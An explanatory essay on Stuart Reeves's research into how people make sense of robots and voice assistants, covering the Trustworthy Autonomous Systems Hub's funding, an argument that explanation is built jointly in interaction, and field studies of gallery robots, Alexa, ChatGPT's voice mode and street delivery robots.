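# Stuart Reeves, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub and explanation in practice

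## Stuart Reeves, the Hub and the study of everyday interaction

Stuart Reeves is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Nottingham. He works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and mostly looks at what people do around machines in ordinary places. He and his colleagues have asked what would count as explaining a machine's puzzling actions to the person in front of it, a question that becomes more pressing as robots and AI systems leave the laboratory.

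For *On Being Guided*, Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) filmed visitors following a wheeled robot on a tour of an exhibition in a Nottingham gallery. At one point the robot rolled backwards and forwards near a corner of the room because two other visitors were standing at the tour's next stop. One of the two glanced at the visitor on the tour, who pointed at the robot, and the pair stepped aside. The robot then began its presentation facing the wall. An engineer could have told the pair that they were blocking the robot's target position and that its software tries again from another direction, but pointing was enough to get them to move. Whether the gesture also explained anything depends on what counts as an explanation.

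### Reeves's work

According to his university profile, Reeves took his first degree and doctorate at Nottingham, then held research posts at the University of Glasgow and at Horizon, Nottingham's digital economy research institute. He won a fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, in 2013 and became an assistant professor in 2017. He belongs to Nottingham's Mixed Reality Lab and, according to his biography in Ingenuity Labs' *CREATE ADVENTOR Presents* (2026), leads the university's Social Interaction and Technology group.

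He has studied settings as varied as streets, museums, family homes, a design consultancy and the control room of a game that performers and online players acted out across a city. In most of them, he has been interested in the effort people must make for a technology to work at all. One study he wrote with Christian Greiffenhagen and Xinzhi Xu is about a hotel in China where guests checked in by facial recognition. Guests composed their faces and held their bodies so that the camera would recognise them, and people nearby sometimes adjusted theirs to avoid recognition, which the software's success rate alone would not reflect.

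A paper Reeves wrote alone in 2019 deals with usability testing, in which a company watches people try out a product and notes where they run into trouble. He watched the observers and found that they worked out between themselves which moments counted as trouble and let other candidates drop, whereas the usual view is that any competent observer can read the troubles off the session. The paper seems to anticipate the later argument about explanation, since in both cases people have to bring about what looks like the output of a procedure.

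On his web page, Reeves remarks on the "considerable hype" around robots and AI and writes that "we are better off looking at concrete examples" of these technologies in use if we want to know what kind of thing they are. The drawback is that each study is tied to a particular machine of its day. The gallery robot, for example, could do little more than play a fixed sequence of videos and speech, so findings about how people coped with it may not carry over to a machine that can reply to them.

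### The Hub, and who paid for what

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, or TAS Hub, started in September 2020. It was part of a £33 million programme funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding body, on autonomous systems, meaning technologies that sense their surroundings, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. The term covered driverless cars, drones and automated credit scoring. At launch, £12 million of this funding was for the Hub, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The University of Southampton led the Hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners. Its job was to coordinate the programme's research "nodes", groups that each took one theme, such as governance and regulation.

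The Hub's declared aim was systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* page associates the first with assurance and certification, and the second with the judgement of users, industry and the public. Pedestrians might avoid a delivery robot that has passed every safety test, or welcome one that nobody has tested properly. Research like Reeves's has more to offer on whether people trust a system in practice than on whether it is trustworthy in principle.

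*Please Follow Me to the Next Stop* (Reyes-Cruz, Boudouraki and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, the gallery project. The researchers first showed the gallery's managers some videos and explained what the robot could do. The managers still worried about how it moved and whether it would avoid people and exhibits, so they came to the lab to watch a robot drive around a mock museum room. In February 2024 the team brought a different model to the gallery on a day when it was closed to the public, and led it through the rooms so it could build a map. An attendant watched. When the team asked her whether she trusted the robot, she said she did, because she had been there for the mapping, had seen the tests and had been able to ask questions at the time.

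This is one attendant's account, given to the people who had brought the robot, and the gallery belongs to their university. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that some trust in research projects may have existed there already. Still, the attendant based her view on a day of watching and asking questions, whereas a verbal explanation with videos had not been enough for the managers.

The same project is the firmest link between Reeves and the Hub. It began under a one-year Hub grant, and Reeves wrote the case study with ten co-authors. Its acknowledgements include the Hub's own grant, EP/V00784X/1. The 2026 paper on following the robot, with Reeves as second author, also acknowledges that grant. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Augmented robotic telepresence (ART)* (Reyes-Cruz, Phypers and colleagues, 2023), describes a prototype for visiting a place remotely through a robot. It was presented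 at the First International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. *Telepresence*, an episode of the Hub's podcast by Riley, featured a project named "TAS ART", which is almost certainly the same work. Horia Maior, one of the paper's authors, spoke for the project.

None of this means Reeves held a post at the Hub. The University of Nottingham named Derek McAuley as its project lead at the launch, and the Mixed Reality Laboratory's page *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020) lists Joel Fischer, a frequent co-author of Reeves, as the contact. Reeves's university profile lists positions at Horizon but none at the Hub. These documents support only the claim that he co-wrote research the Hub funded, and his employer's place among the three universities isn't evidence of a larger role. He may have had some further part in the Hub that the documents leave out.

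His best-known robot study had other funding. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024), a prize-winning paper on how passers-by deal with delivery robots, credits a Swedish programme and EPSRC grant EP/T022493/1, which belongs to Horizon. The University of Edinburgh's *Next Generation Digital Economy Centre* page identifies the grant as "Trusted Data Driven Products", worth £4,075,505 and running from August 2020 to July 2025 across six universities. It funded research on personal data and the products that companies build from it, and Horizon's *Trusted Data-Driven Products* (2024) presentation lists Reeves among the investigators.

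The two grants could be confused. They started within about a month of each other, EPSRC was involved in both, both use the word "trust", and McAuley was director of Horizon when he led Nottingham's part in the Hub. The Hub's grant was much larger. Eike Schneiders, a researcher who worked on Hub projects, puts it at £14,069,722 in *Selected projects*, somewhat above the figure at launch.

Responsible AI UK, a later and larger programme (£26,768,601 by the same list), also funded the gallery research and then Reeves's own project. In *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public*, Reeves describes filming on streets where delivery robots operate. He chose dull encounters over those that make the news, such as people rescuing robots from snow or vandalising them. The people he lists include shopkeepers, window cleaners, cyclists and pedestrians with buggies. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, is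 funding a follow-on study in Stockholm.

The funding matters for how one reads the argument about explanation, which comes from the conference contribution *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?* (Albert, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2023). It lists thirteen authors alphabetically, including Reeves. Horizon's notice of the same title introduces him as a Horizon co-investigator and does not mention the Hub. So there is no reason to treat the argument as the Hub's position, and little reason to treat it as Reeves's alone.

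### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. One common type of method compares the model's score for this applicant with its score for an average applicant and divides the difference among the inputs. If she falls 30 points short, the method might attribute 15 of them to a missed payment, 10 to high credit card balances and 5 to a short time at her current address. The bank can then send her those factors in that order. The list is the same for every reader, and a researcher can check it without involving any of them, by removing the missed payment, running the model again and seeing whether the score changes as the list implies. Albert and colleagues are referring to this sort of work when they say that XAI usually measures explainability with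 technical methods for evaluating and auditing automated decisions. The applicant, however, may want to know whether the bank has confused her with someone else, or which debt to pay off first, and she will probably ask a clerk.

### Ethnomethodology and conversation analysis

Reeves approaches such situations from a different tradition, which combines ethnomethodology and conversation analysis (EMCA). Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to produce and recognise orderly everyday activity. Conversation analysis is the study of recorded interaction, turn by turn, to see how people organise it.

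People queuing at a bakery stand a certain distance apart, face roughly the same way and shuffle forward when the person ahead does, all without instructions. Standing like this also shows everyone else that they are queuing. In EMCA, this makes the action *accountable*, meaning that people do it so that others present can see what it is and make sense of it. The word does not have its legal sense of being answerable for something. When somebody stands a little too far to one side, a newcomer will ask "are you in the queue?", and the reply might be "no, just looking at the cakes". The person gives a spoken account because it was no longer obvious from their position what they were doing.

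Talk works in a similar way. If one friend asks "are you doing anything tonight?" and the other replies "why?", the reply shows that the second friend took the question as leading up to an invitation or a request for a favour. An analyst does not need to guess what either friend was thinking, because each turn shows how its speaker understood the one before. This is why EMCA analysts pay so much attention to the order and timing of what people do, and why they want recordings.

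The gallery footage shows many things that nobody would think to mention in an interview. To move on, visitors had to stand directly in the robot's path and tap "Next Stop" on its screen. They then stepped away and waited to see which way it was heading before following it. One visitor stepped forward while the robot was still turning, had to stop when it set off in an unexpected direction, and lined up again. On another tour, the robot passed very close to someone photographing an exhibit, and one of the two people following the robot pointed it out as the photographer turned round. Followers also sometimes apologised for the robot. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues interpret this as a mundane kind of moral accountability, in which whoever is visibly "with" the robot may have to answer for what it does. They note that doing the same for a human guide would be absurd.

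An interview would have collected what visitors remembered and thought worth telling. To use a laboratory score, such as a rating of trust from one to seven, the researcher must decide beforehand what matters, and experimenters often discard the odd moments when things go wrong. A recording keeps the half-step and the glance, so the analyst can go back to them. Reeves and his colleagues put audio recorders in people's homes for the same reason. *Talking with Alexa* (Reeves and Porcheron, 2018) describes five households that each had an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, for a month. The recordings include each family's conversation before, during and after their exchanges with the device.

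The samples are small by the standards of experimental research. The gallery study covers ten tours, with a little over two and a half hours of video and 49 moves from one stop to the next, all with adults in one gallery in one week. The visitors knew about the cameras, and one couple may have exaggerated their side-steps around the robot for the camera operator. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues answer that they are after "transferability", meaning that a reader should be able to recognise the same practice elsewhere, and that this does not depend on the number of cases. That seems right for a claim about how people manage to follow a robot, since a few clear cases can show how they do it. A few cases could not show how often the trouble arises, or whether one way of explaining a machine works better than another.

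## The argument that explanation is something people do together

In November 2023, Albert, Reeves and eleven co-authors wrote an abstract for a Paderborn University conference on how to tell whether one explanation works better than another. The organiser was TRR 318, a German research centre that studies explanation between people and between people and machines. Its call for abstracts, *Measuring Understanding* (2023), requested ways to "measure and operationalise" the understanding that a successful explanation produces. Albert and colleagues questioned the technical idea of explanation behind such measurements. Their abstract contains no findings, so their position depends on its reasoning and on what other researchers have recorded.

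### The steps of the argument

Albert and colleagues begin with Tim Miller's point that explaining something is usually a social action. On this view, explaining is something one person does with another, like inviting or apologising. They grant, citing Cynthia Rudin, that transparent models can help people see into the "black boxes" behind legal, financial and medical decisions. But they follow Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues in holding that effective explanations, however accurate, always involve *co-construction*, in which explainer and recipient build the explanation together and adjust to each other. They see a model that leaves no room for this as a "one-size-fits-all" solution that may not meet users' expectations of a proper explanation.

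The authors say no more than that in the abstract. The strongest version of the argument needs three more claims, which they do not spell out and which the following paragraphs reconstruct from conversation analysis. The first is that an explanation answers a trouble or question that arises at a particular moment. The second is that what the participants do next settles whether the explanation was enough. The third, which follows from these, is that the same words can explain something in one setting and fail to in another.

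Much of the support for these claims comes from Fasel Lauzon (2015), *The interactional architecture of explanations in the second language classroom*, which analysed video of twenty French lessons at a high school in German-speaking Switzerland and collected 105 explanations that involved more than one speaker. In one lesson the class was discussing a cartoon in which a teacher threatens that the next pupil to leave the circumflex off "brûler" (to burn) "will have to deal with me". A student called Danielle put up her hand and asked what the last words meant. Her teacher replied that it meant "I will punish him", and was adding that she would show him it wasn't acceptable when Danielle said "ah". The teacher carried on for another phrase, then called on someone else.

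Fasel Lauzon divides such episodes into an opening, a core and a closing. In the opening, somebody shows that there is a problem of understanding. The core offers a candidate solution, and in the closing the recipient accepts it. Danielle's "ah" came early because she had interrupted the lesson and wanted to keep the interruption short. Teachers and students who were explaining often went on past that point, looking for a better wording. Fasel Lauzon concludes that whoever opens an episode cannot decide alone when it is complete. Tidy cases like Danielle's were exceptions in the collection. Many episodes combined different actions, and the boundaries between the three parts were sometimes blurred.

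Her evidence is weaker for the claim that explanations respond to a trouble. She searched for moments when something struck the participants as strange or when not all of them understood it, so she was partly selecting for explanations that began with a trouble. She also found explanations that teachers had planned for the lesson, which didn't require anyone to be confused. It seems safer to say that explanations often respond to a trouble than that they always do.

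### An invented exchange

In an invented example, a woman is paying at a self-service till with a camera above the bagging area, where she has put her umbrella. The till stops and the screen shows "Unscanned object in bagging area, confidence 94%", which is accurate. She looks over her shopping and scans a loaf again, but the message comes back. An attendant glances across and says "it's your umbrella". The woman says "oh" and picks it up, and the attendant removes the duplicate charge for the loaf.

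The attendant's remark contains less information than the message, leaving out the camera, the confidence figure and the rule that stopped the till. But the attendant had seen the shopper scan the loaf twice, and so could tell that she thought the problem was with her shopping. If she had answered "but I brought it with me", the attendant would have had to explain more, perhaps by saying that the camera can't tell whose things are whose.

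That afternoon a technician comes in because the till keeps stopping, and finds the same message in the log. For him it is a decent explanation, because he can see from it which check stopped the till and that the detection was not borderline. Being told "It's your umbrella" would not have helped him.

By this standard, the gallery visitor who pointed at the robot probably did explain something, since the pair in its way stepped aside. They may have learned only that a robot needed the space. Nobody asked why it was rolling backwards and forwards, so no further explanation was needed.

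### Why the authors propose no general metric

According to Horizon's notice, the authors were not trying to establish a "systematic or generalisable metric for explainability across interactional settings". The notice gives no reason, but one follows from the argument. The same umbrella message would score well with the technician and badly with the shopper, so a single score would describe neither case. Looking for typical wording would not help either. As Fasel Lauzon points out, what looks like explaining can usually also pass for informing, answering or describing, and almost any remark can explain something if it comes in the right place.

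The authors offered a conversation analysis of episodes in which people deal with AI in everyday settings, with different technologies, users and tasks. They hoped this would extend the technical idea of explanation and encourage researchers to reflect on it. Sylvaine Tuncer, one of the thirteen authors, gave a keynote at the same conference. In her abstract for TRR 318, she suggests treating understanding and explanation as "continuous, collaborative accomplishments", which an analyst can follow on video as people adjust to one another.

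The more usual approach treats understanding as a result. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), which came out of the same research centre, describes understanding as the goal of a successful explanation. Researchers can test for a result, for instance by asking people to predict what the system will do next. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems would probably want such a test more than a collection of video clips. However, the authors rejected only a metric that would hold across settings. Under their argument, a supermarket could still try two wordings on the same kind of till and count how often shoppers call for help.

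### Suchman's photocopier

The argument is older than explainable AI. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had written a plan for each copying job, and the system displayed instructions according to how far through the plan the user seemed to be. It could detect button presses and open lids, but not the users' talk or puzzled looks. Sometimes a user misunderstood an instruction and did something that happened to fit the plan. The system then displayed the next instruction, which the user took as a sign of having got it right.

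Suchman argued that people use plans to orient themselves and work out their actions as they go. According to *Being Smart About Artificial Intelligence* (Reeves, 2022), a short blog article, she criticised AI researchers for treating formal plans as adequate descriptions of everyday interaction. An explanation can have the same fault, because a message generated from the machine's plan describes the point the machine has reached, while the person reading it may be at a quite different one.

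Paul Luff made the connection to explanation in a keynote to a workshop in May 2021, two years before the Paderborn paper. His abstract is in the workshop's report, *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable Autonomous Physical Systems* (2021). He proposed to return to Suchman's book, use examples of everyday explanations to consider what explanation and trust are, and discuss two current projects. One, THuMP, was about whether techniques such as automated planning and visualisation could help make systems explainable, and the other was about how to investigate the trustworthiness of autonomous systems. Luff suggested that "situated action" and a particular notion of context were still relevant to such work. So he was applying Suchman's ideas alongside attempts to build explainable systems, rather than treating them as a reason to abandon those attempts.

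Albert and colleagues do not mention Suchman in their abstract, so it is unclear how directly they drew on her. Reeves openly acknowledges his own debt to her. He writes that he is reminded of her whenever researchers in his tradition turn to AI, and that he often wonders whether they are adding much to what she had already shown.

### What does not carry over between the fields

That remark comes from Reeves (2022), *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion piece he wrote alone. In it he thanks a research network on AI. Its main organisers, Albert, Katharina Cyra and Hannah Pelikan, were all later among the thirteen. He credits EPSRC grant EP/T022493/1 for funding, and the same grant supported the study of delivery robots.

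Two fields are *incommensurable* when they lack a common measure, so that a result in one does not bear on a claim in the other, even where both use the same word. Reeves takes the idea from a 1993 paper by D. Lawrence Wieder, who argued that this can seriously hamper an exchange of ideas from the start. In AI, Reeves thinks, the trouble often starts with vocabulary. Researchers give a technical meaning to an everyday word such as "learning" or "recognition", which is harmless in itself. But when the technical word returns to ordinary talk, its meaning blends with the everyday one, and a program that matches images well seems to recognise a face as a friend would. Reeves suspects that a grand question such as "can machines think?" is easier to set aside than a modestly worded claim that a machine is parsing a sentence.

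He names "explainable AI" as a concept that ethnomethodologists might criticise, but he does not work through the case of "explanation". The 2023 paper reads like an attempt to do so. The word seems to fit the pattern he describes. The loan applicant's list of factors is an explanation in XAI's technical sense, but when the bank sends it to her and tells her she has had an explanation, it is using the word in its everyday sense.

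Taken strictly, incommensurability would also weaken the criticism in the 2023 paper. If "explanation" were only a technical term in XAI, it would hardly matter that the lists fail to satisfy bank customers. The criticism applies because XAI researchers say they want to make systems understandable to people, and ordinary people will judge whether they have.

Findings about interaction do not easily turn into designs either. Reeves calls the step from a study to a design a "leap", because researchers design a study around their own questions and its findings may not point to any particular product. An engineer who read Fasel Lauzon might build a system with an opening, a core and a closing, where the closing is a box that asks "Did this answer your question?" Many users would press "yes" to get rid of the box. Danielle's "ah" was informative partly because nobody had asked her for it, and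 she could just as easily have said she still didn't follow.

Reeves also worries about who will set the terms when the fields work together. Technologists have more money, and researchers who depend on them may start to select findings that look useful to a designer. He has seen something like this in human-computer interaction, where textbooks turned Suchman's critique into "situated action theory" and presented it as one theory among others. He calls the subordinate role "service" and admits that some of his own work probably falls under it. Damien Rudaz, another of the thirteen, has since taken up the problem in *The (Ir)relevance of Ethnomethodology and Conversation Analysis for Technology Companies* (2025).

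The 2022 paper consists largely of questions and offers no instructions for building these findings into a system. Reeves and Porcheron (2022) are more definite in *Conversational AI*, arguing that designers need to understand how people regulate an AI system within a setting more than they need to make it a better "participant" in conversation. At the till, this might mean a display that shows the attendant which object set off the camera, rather than a till that can hold a conversation.

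### Whether a system can supply an explanation

In the 2023 abstract, Albert and colleagues name the system and its user as the two parties to an explanation and require contributions from both. Their argument supports the claim that a system's output is not an explanation until the user takes it up. Until then it is a candidate, in Fasel Lauzon's sense, which the user may accept, question or ignore. This does not imply that machines cannot explain. By the same argument, a doctor's letter is not an explanation until the patient has read it, but doctors can still explain things.

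EMCA researchers have reasons to disagree about whether a system that answers follow-up questions could do the rest. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of people talking to voice agents, analyses how a user treats an agent's response as a request, a question or a greeting, whatever model produced it. By that standard, if the shopper treats the till's reply as an explanation and acts on it, an analyst has no grounds for overruling her. But Graham Button and colleagues, whose 1995 book *Computers, Minds and Conduct* Reeves often cites, held that it is a conceptual mistake to confuse what a machine does with human action, however alike they look. Reeves is clearly sympathetic to their view, which is awkward because his method is to follow the participants' own understanding. In the 2022 paper, he asks whether analysts should rely on that understanding alone.

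A rival account from philosophy can deal with the umbrella without any co-construction. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) attributes it to James Woodward and other "interventionists", who analyse explanation in terms of what would change if one intervened on a cause. For them, once it is clear which "why?" question needs an answer, the quality of the answer does not depend on the conversation around it. The paper goes on to explore the opposite approach. On the interventionist account, the till's message answered the wrong question, and a designer could fix that with "Please remove your own belongings". A better message might well have made the attendant's help unnecessary, but the shopper had not asked anything. The attendant worked out the shopper's question from the second scan of the loaf, and somebody has to do that work before Woodward's standard can apply. The interactional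 argument has much less to add where the user has already typed in a precise question, as the technician might.

It also offers little help in judging whether an explanation is true. According to an encyclopedia entry on explanation from ICAR, a French research laboratory, any answer that removes a person's surprise may be satisfactory. Suppose the camera had actually detected a magazine, which slid to the floor as the woman reached for her umbrella. She would still have said "oh", the till would have started again, and she would have gone home with a false explanation. Albert and colleagues could accept this, since they claim only that accuracy is not enough. But a recording of the two people at the till might have looked and sounded the same, so someone would have had to check what the camera detected to find the mistake.

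## How people make sense of voice assistants and street robots

Reeves and his colleagues have recorded many people trying to work out what a machine is doing. Most of these field studies are about topics other than explanation, such as how a family keeps a conversation going around a voice assistant or how pedestrians get past a robot. The link to explanation is therefore an inference from the recordings, except where the researchers draw it themselves.

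### An Echo at the dinner table

In one of the earliest of these studies, *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues analysed recordings from five households that had each lived with an Amazon Echo for a month. A second device kept the last minute of sound in memory. Whenever it detected "Alexa", the word that wakes the Echo, it saved that minute and recorded the next. The team collected more than six hours of audio, with 883 requests.

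The published excerpts come from one family, whom the researchers call the Kents. At dinner Susan, the mother, told the Echo to "set us a family quiz". It replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question it had heard. Her daughter Emma repeated the command almost word for word and got much the same reply. Emma's brother Liam added "please", which made the others laugh, and this time the Echo replied that it couldn't understand the question. Carl, the father, shortened the command to "family quiz" and then tried "enable family quiz". The Echo asked whether they wanted to enable "Neil Family Quiz", and Susan answered with a loud "yes".

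The family had given a command, but the replies referred to a question. Porcheron and colleagues point out that this could have led the family to look for the wrong fault. The Kents seem to have ignored the wording and taken each reply only as a sign of failure, so they kept varying the command. If the verb was the problem, they could not have learned that from the three apologies.

When the family tried to start another game, Beat the Intro, the Echo was silent for five seconds. "She didn't like that," said Emma, and tried again herself. Her remark wasn't technical, but it accounted for the silence well enough for the family to move on. Porcheron and colleagues mention explanation only in passing, when they describe the accounts people give of their own actions as "'explanations', perhaps". This leaves open whether a machine's reply can serve a similar purpose.

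Fischer, Reeves and colleagues (2019) used the same recordings to study that question in *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design*. Progressivity is conversation analysts' term for people's concern with keeping talk moving. Someone who can't answer a question will often give a reason, such as "I don't know, I've not looked at it", which the other person can use to continue the conversation. Fischer and colleagues looked for anything comparable in the Echo's replies, and judged each reply by what the user did next.

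In their main example, a man called Rob asked the Echo to start some white noise, drawing out the word "start". It replied "sorry, I'm having trouble understanding". Rob waited about three seconds and repeated the command with a shorter "start", and the noise came on. Fischer and colleagues suggest that "trouble understanding" pointed him to his pronunciation, and conclude that giving an account of a non-answer can help people recover. *Getting it done with a voice interface* (2020), a summary by Nottingham's doctoral training centre, Horizon CDT, repeats the lesson for designers that an apology with no account of what went wrong doesn't help the user make progress.

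The evidence for this is thin. Fischer and colleagues write only that the reply "may have played a part", and they call their examples preliminary. Rob might have spoken more crisply after any failure. Emma also changed her delivery when she repeated the quiz command, even though little in the reply she had just heard, besides the word "heard", suggested a problem with sound.

Another reply was more informative. When Emma asked for Beat the Intro, the Echo asked whether she wanted to hear "a station for b b intro". This showed her how the device had transcribed her words and what it was about to do, and she said "no" before it had finished. The game still didn't start, but she avoided a radio station. An account like this can be useful because it exposes a mistake early, even if it doesn't help anyone fix it. Fischer and colleagues suggest that designers consider having a device repeat the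 words it has transcribed, but they note that a longer reply delays the user's next attempt.

In their chapter on conversational AI, Reeves and Porcheron use recordings like these to dispute a well-known claim by Nass and colleagues that computers are "social actors", to which people mindlessly apply the scripts they use with one another. They argue that people instead regulate the device as part of whatever else is going on. At the Kents' dinner, for example, Emma said "Alexa", her mother Susan told her to hold on, and Emma asked for music anyway, raising her voice over Susan's. Susan then told the Echo to open a quiz. Mother and daughter were competing with each other over the Echo. The laughter suggests that the family heard Liam's "please" as a joke, although that word and Emma's "she" might seem to support Nass.

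If Reeves and Porcheron are right, much of the explaining around a voice assistant happens between the people in the room, and the device's reply matters mainly as material for those explanations.

### Newer voice agents

The Echo in these recordings could handle little beyond single commands, and some of its problems have persisted. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a nine-month case study of one adult with Down syndrome, found that a commercial assistant still depended on particular wordings and lost context between turns. The study suggests that assistants built on large language models could overcome several of these problems.

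*Everything Counts*, a 2025 study by Rudaz and two colleagues in which Reeves was not involved, includes an assistant of this newer type, ChatGPT's voice mode. It uses 11 recordings of people in Brittany talking with ChatGPT and 100 older recordings of museum visitors with a robot called Pepper. In one of the ChatGPT recordings, the agent was explaining a card game to a beginner, Cédric, and said that players generally start with ten cards. A friend who knew the game held up three fingers and mouthed "three". Cédric told the agent that they would play with three, and it replied that three was perfect to start with.

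The friends whispered and mouthed their corrections because the agent might respond to any speech it detected. The agent and the friends thus both explained the game to Cédric, but the agent had no access to the friends' part of the explanation.

In another recording, a woman with very poor sight wanted the agent to read her a newspaper article. She kept saying "oui" or "d'accord", as listeners do to encourage a speaker to go on, and the agent broke off mid-sentence. After the fifth time she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, and she made no more such sounds in the several minutes that remained. She was learning to withhold the kind of signal Danielle gave in the French lesson described earlier, when she said "ah" and so let her teacher know that the explanation had worked.

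*Everything Counts* traces the interruptions to software that treats any speech followed by a pause as a complete turn. Researchers already had better methods in 2025, but hardly any commercial products used them, so the interruptions may not last. More importantly, people had to adjust to Pepper and ChatGPT in similar ways, even though ChatGPT was far better at composing replies.

### Delivery robots and accommodation work

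People usually have even less information about robots they meet on the street. Pelikan and colleagues followed delivery robots run by Starship Technologies, six-wheeled boxes about knee height that weigh around 35 kilograms. The customer has an app, but passers-by must make sense of the robot from its behaviour alone.

Reeves and Cantarutti filmed for three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton between August 2022 and March 2023. They sometimes placed orders themselves so they could follow a robot from the shop to the delivery point. Pelikan and colleagues report about 12 hours of video. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, report about six hours for the same three days, presumably because the higher figure counts both researchers' cameras. Pelikan spent a week in Tallinn, where she took notes and checked the British observations against what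 she saw.

In one episode, a window cleaner noticed a robot approaching, stopped work and made room for it on the pavement. A person would normally hurry through such a gap, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner said "come on, then", possibly to the researcher who was filming, followed by "hurry up", and gave the robot a little kick. The cleaner had done the robot a favour and was getting impatient, but a clip of the kick alone would look like the robot abuse that other researchers have documented.

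Pelikan and colleagues call such favours *accommodation work*, the small adjustments people make so that a robot can carry on. A restaurant worker, for example, pulled in a trolley and waited for a robot to pass before placing a traffic cone. The researchers add that accommodating a robot does not imply accepting it. They describe the cleaner's kick as a "physical account" because it showed onlookers that the robot needed accommodating. This is "account" in the EMCA sense, in that the cleaner made the robot's slowness intelligible to others, and it is about as close as they come to discussing explanation.

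### The robot that stopped at the floor markings

A pedestrian with a shopping bag was walking a few metres behind a robot and had kept the same distance for about twelve seconds. Then the robot slowed and drifted from side to side, and the gap closed. As it drove over some markings on the ground, it braked so hard that its back wheels lifted into the air. The pedestrian stopped abruptly, with one arm out for balance, and stepped to the left as if to go round. The robot moved off again, and the pedestrian got clear of it only as they reached a road crossing. (These details combine the 2024 and 2025 accounts of what is almost certainly the same incident.)

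Pelikan and colleagues attribute the stop to the robot's obstacle avoidance, and note that no obstruction was visible to a person on the street. The markings are a plausible trigger, but even the two observers who were there to watch and film the robot could only guess at the cause. The researchers did not have the robot's data, and Reeves and colleagues admit that in the field they could not tell when a human operator might have taken over.

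Suppose the software did mistake the markings for an object. Just before the stop, the pedestrian needed to know that the robot was about to brake, and had no time to take in a reason. Once it had stopped, the pedestrian needed to know whether it would stay there, and apparently assumed, wrongly, that it would. A few seconds later, the pedestrian needed neither piece of information. But if the pedestrian had fallen and broken a wrist, the reason would have mattered weeks later, to the pedestrian and probably to an insurer.

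A fault log would suit that later occasion, though it would not have helped the pedestrian avoid a collision. It might record the time, the sensor reading, the label "obstacle" and the command to brake. An engineer could compare it with other stops at the same spot and correct the software. A remote operator could use a one-line version to decide within seconds whether to send the robot on. The log might also show whether the markings caused the stop, which the video cannot show.

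Slowing down over a couple of metres probably would have, since the person behind could have slowed down too. Roboticists call movement *legible* when people can tell from it what a robot will do next. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) mentions one technique, having a robot take a curved path so that people can see where it is heading.

People can misread a robot's movement. At the entrance to a shopping centre, Reeves and colleagues filmed a robot braking hard as someone crossed in front of it. A second pedestrian, who had already stopped to let the robot pass, seems to have taken the braking as an invitation to go first. The robot then drove towards the pedestrian, who had to move quickly out of its way. Brown and colleagues call the same difficulty with self-driving cars "the halting problem". When a car stops, nobody can tell whether it is giving way, and it may set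 off just as another driver does.

It is also doubtful whether a legible stop would count as an explanation. If the robot had braked gently, the pedestrian would have had nothing to ask about, just as someone who can see that people are queuing doesn't need to ask what they are doing. Leaving people with nothing to ask is probably the better aim for a machine that moves among strangers, most of whom want to get past it and will never see it again, although the engineer would still need the log.

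### Who does the work

In their 2025 paper, Reeves and colleagues sort encounters between people and street robots into following and overtaking, passing by, and crossing paths. In almost every case the people changed what they were doing, while the robot only braked or turned, sometimes too late. Three friends walking towards a robot on a wide pavement spread into an arc around it. Someone with a buggy moved towards the shop fronts, found the robot still coming, stopped and blew out their cheeks. Ordinary manners would have let the buggy go first. The researchers conclude that humans do most of the work in these encounters, and that calling them "collaboration" is misleading.

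That seems right for the encounters the researchers describe, though they chose the clearest moments of close contact, when somebody would probably have to give way. Giving way often took little effort, perhaps a sidestep or a twist of the shoulders. It may be much harder for someone in a wheelchair, and the researchers acknowledge that neither of the two who filmed has a physical disability.

Some pedestrians adjusted to the robot well before they had to. Two people walking side by side moved into single file to squeeze past a post as the robot approached. They seem to have expected that it would not make room for them, though there is no sign that anyone had told them this. Robots had been running in Milton Keynes since 2018 and in Northampton since 2020, and the researchers could not know how often any passer-by had met one. People who met them regularly may have learned from experience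 what a newcomer would need explained.

The visitors in the 2026 gallery study had agreed to a tour and knew that the robot was taking them to another exhibit, so they could wait to see which way it went. The pedestrian with the shopping bag, by contrast, had no arrangement with the delivery robot and probably didn't know where it was going.

### Generalising from a few recordings

All the British street footage comes from two towns and one company's robots. The researchers did not study the remote operators who monitor the fleet, or the staff who charge and repair the robots. This matters for explanation because an operator may know why a robot stopped when nobody on the pavement does. None of the studies, of robots or of voice assistants, compared people who were given an explanation with people who were not, so they don't measure whether any explanation helped. The planned two-year study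 in Stockholm will cover different seasons and include workshops with the organisations involved, but the outline on Reeves's list of publications mentions no such comparison.

Pelikan and colleagues argue that the skills people use on the street are already general, whereas the gallery researchers defended their small sample by appealing to transferability. People reuse familiar ways of walking and talking, and adapt them when something unfamiliar turns up. On this view, a single recording can show a method that many people share. Porcheron and colleagues defend their use of one family, the Kents, on similar grounds. They present the family as an example of methods they found across all their recordings, and leave it to later research to confirm or refute the findings.

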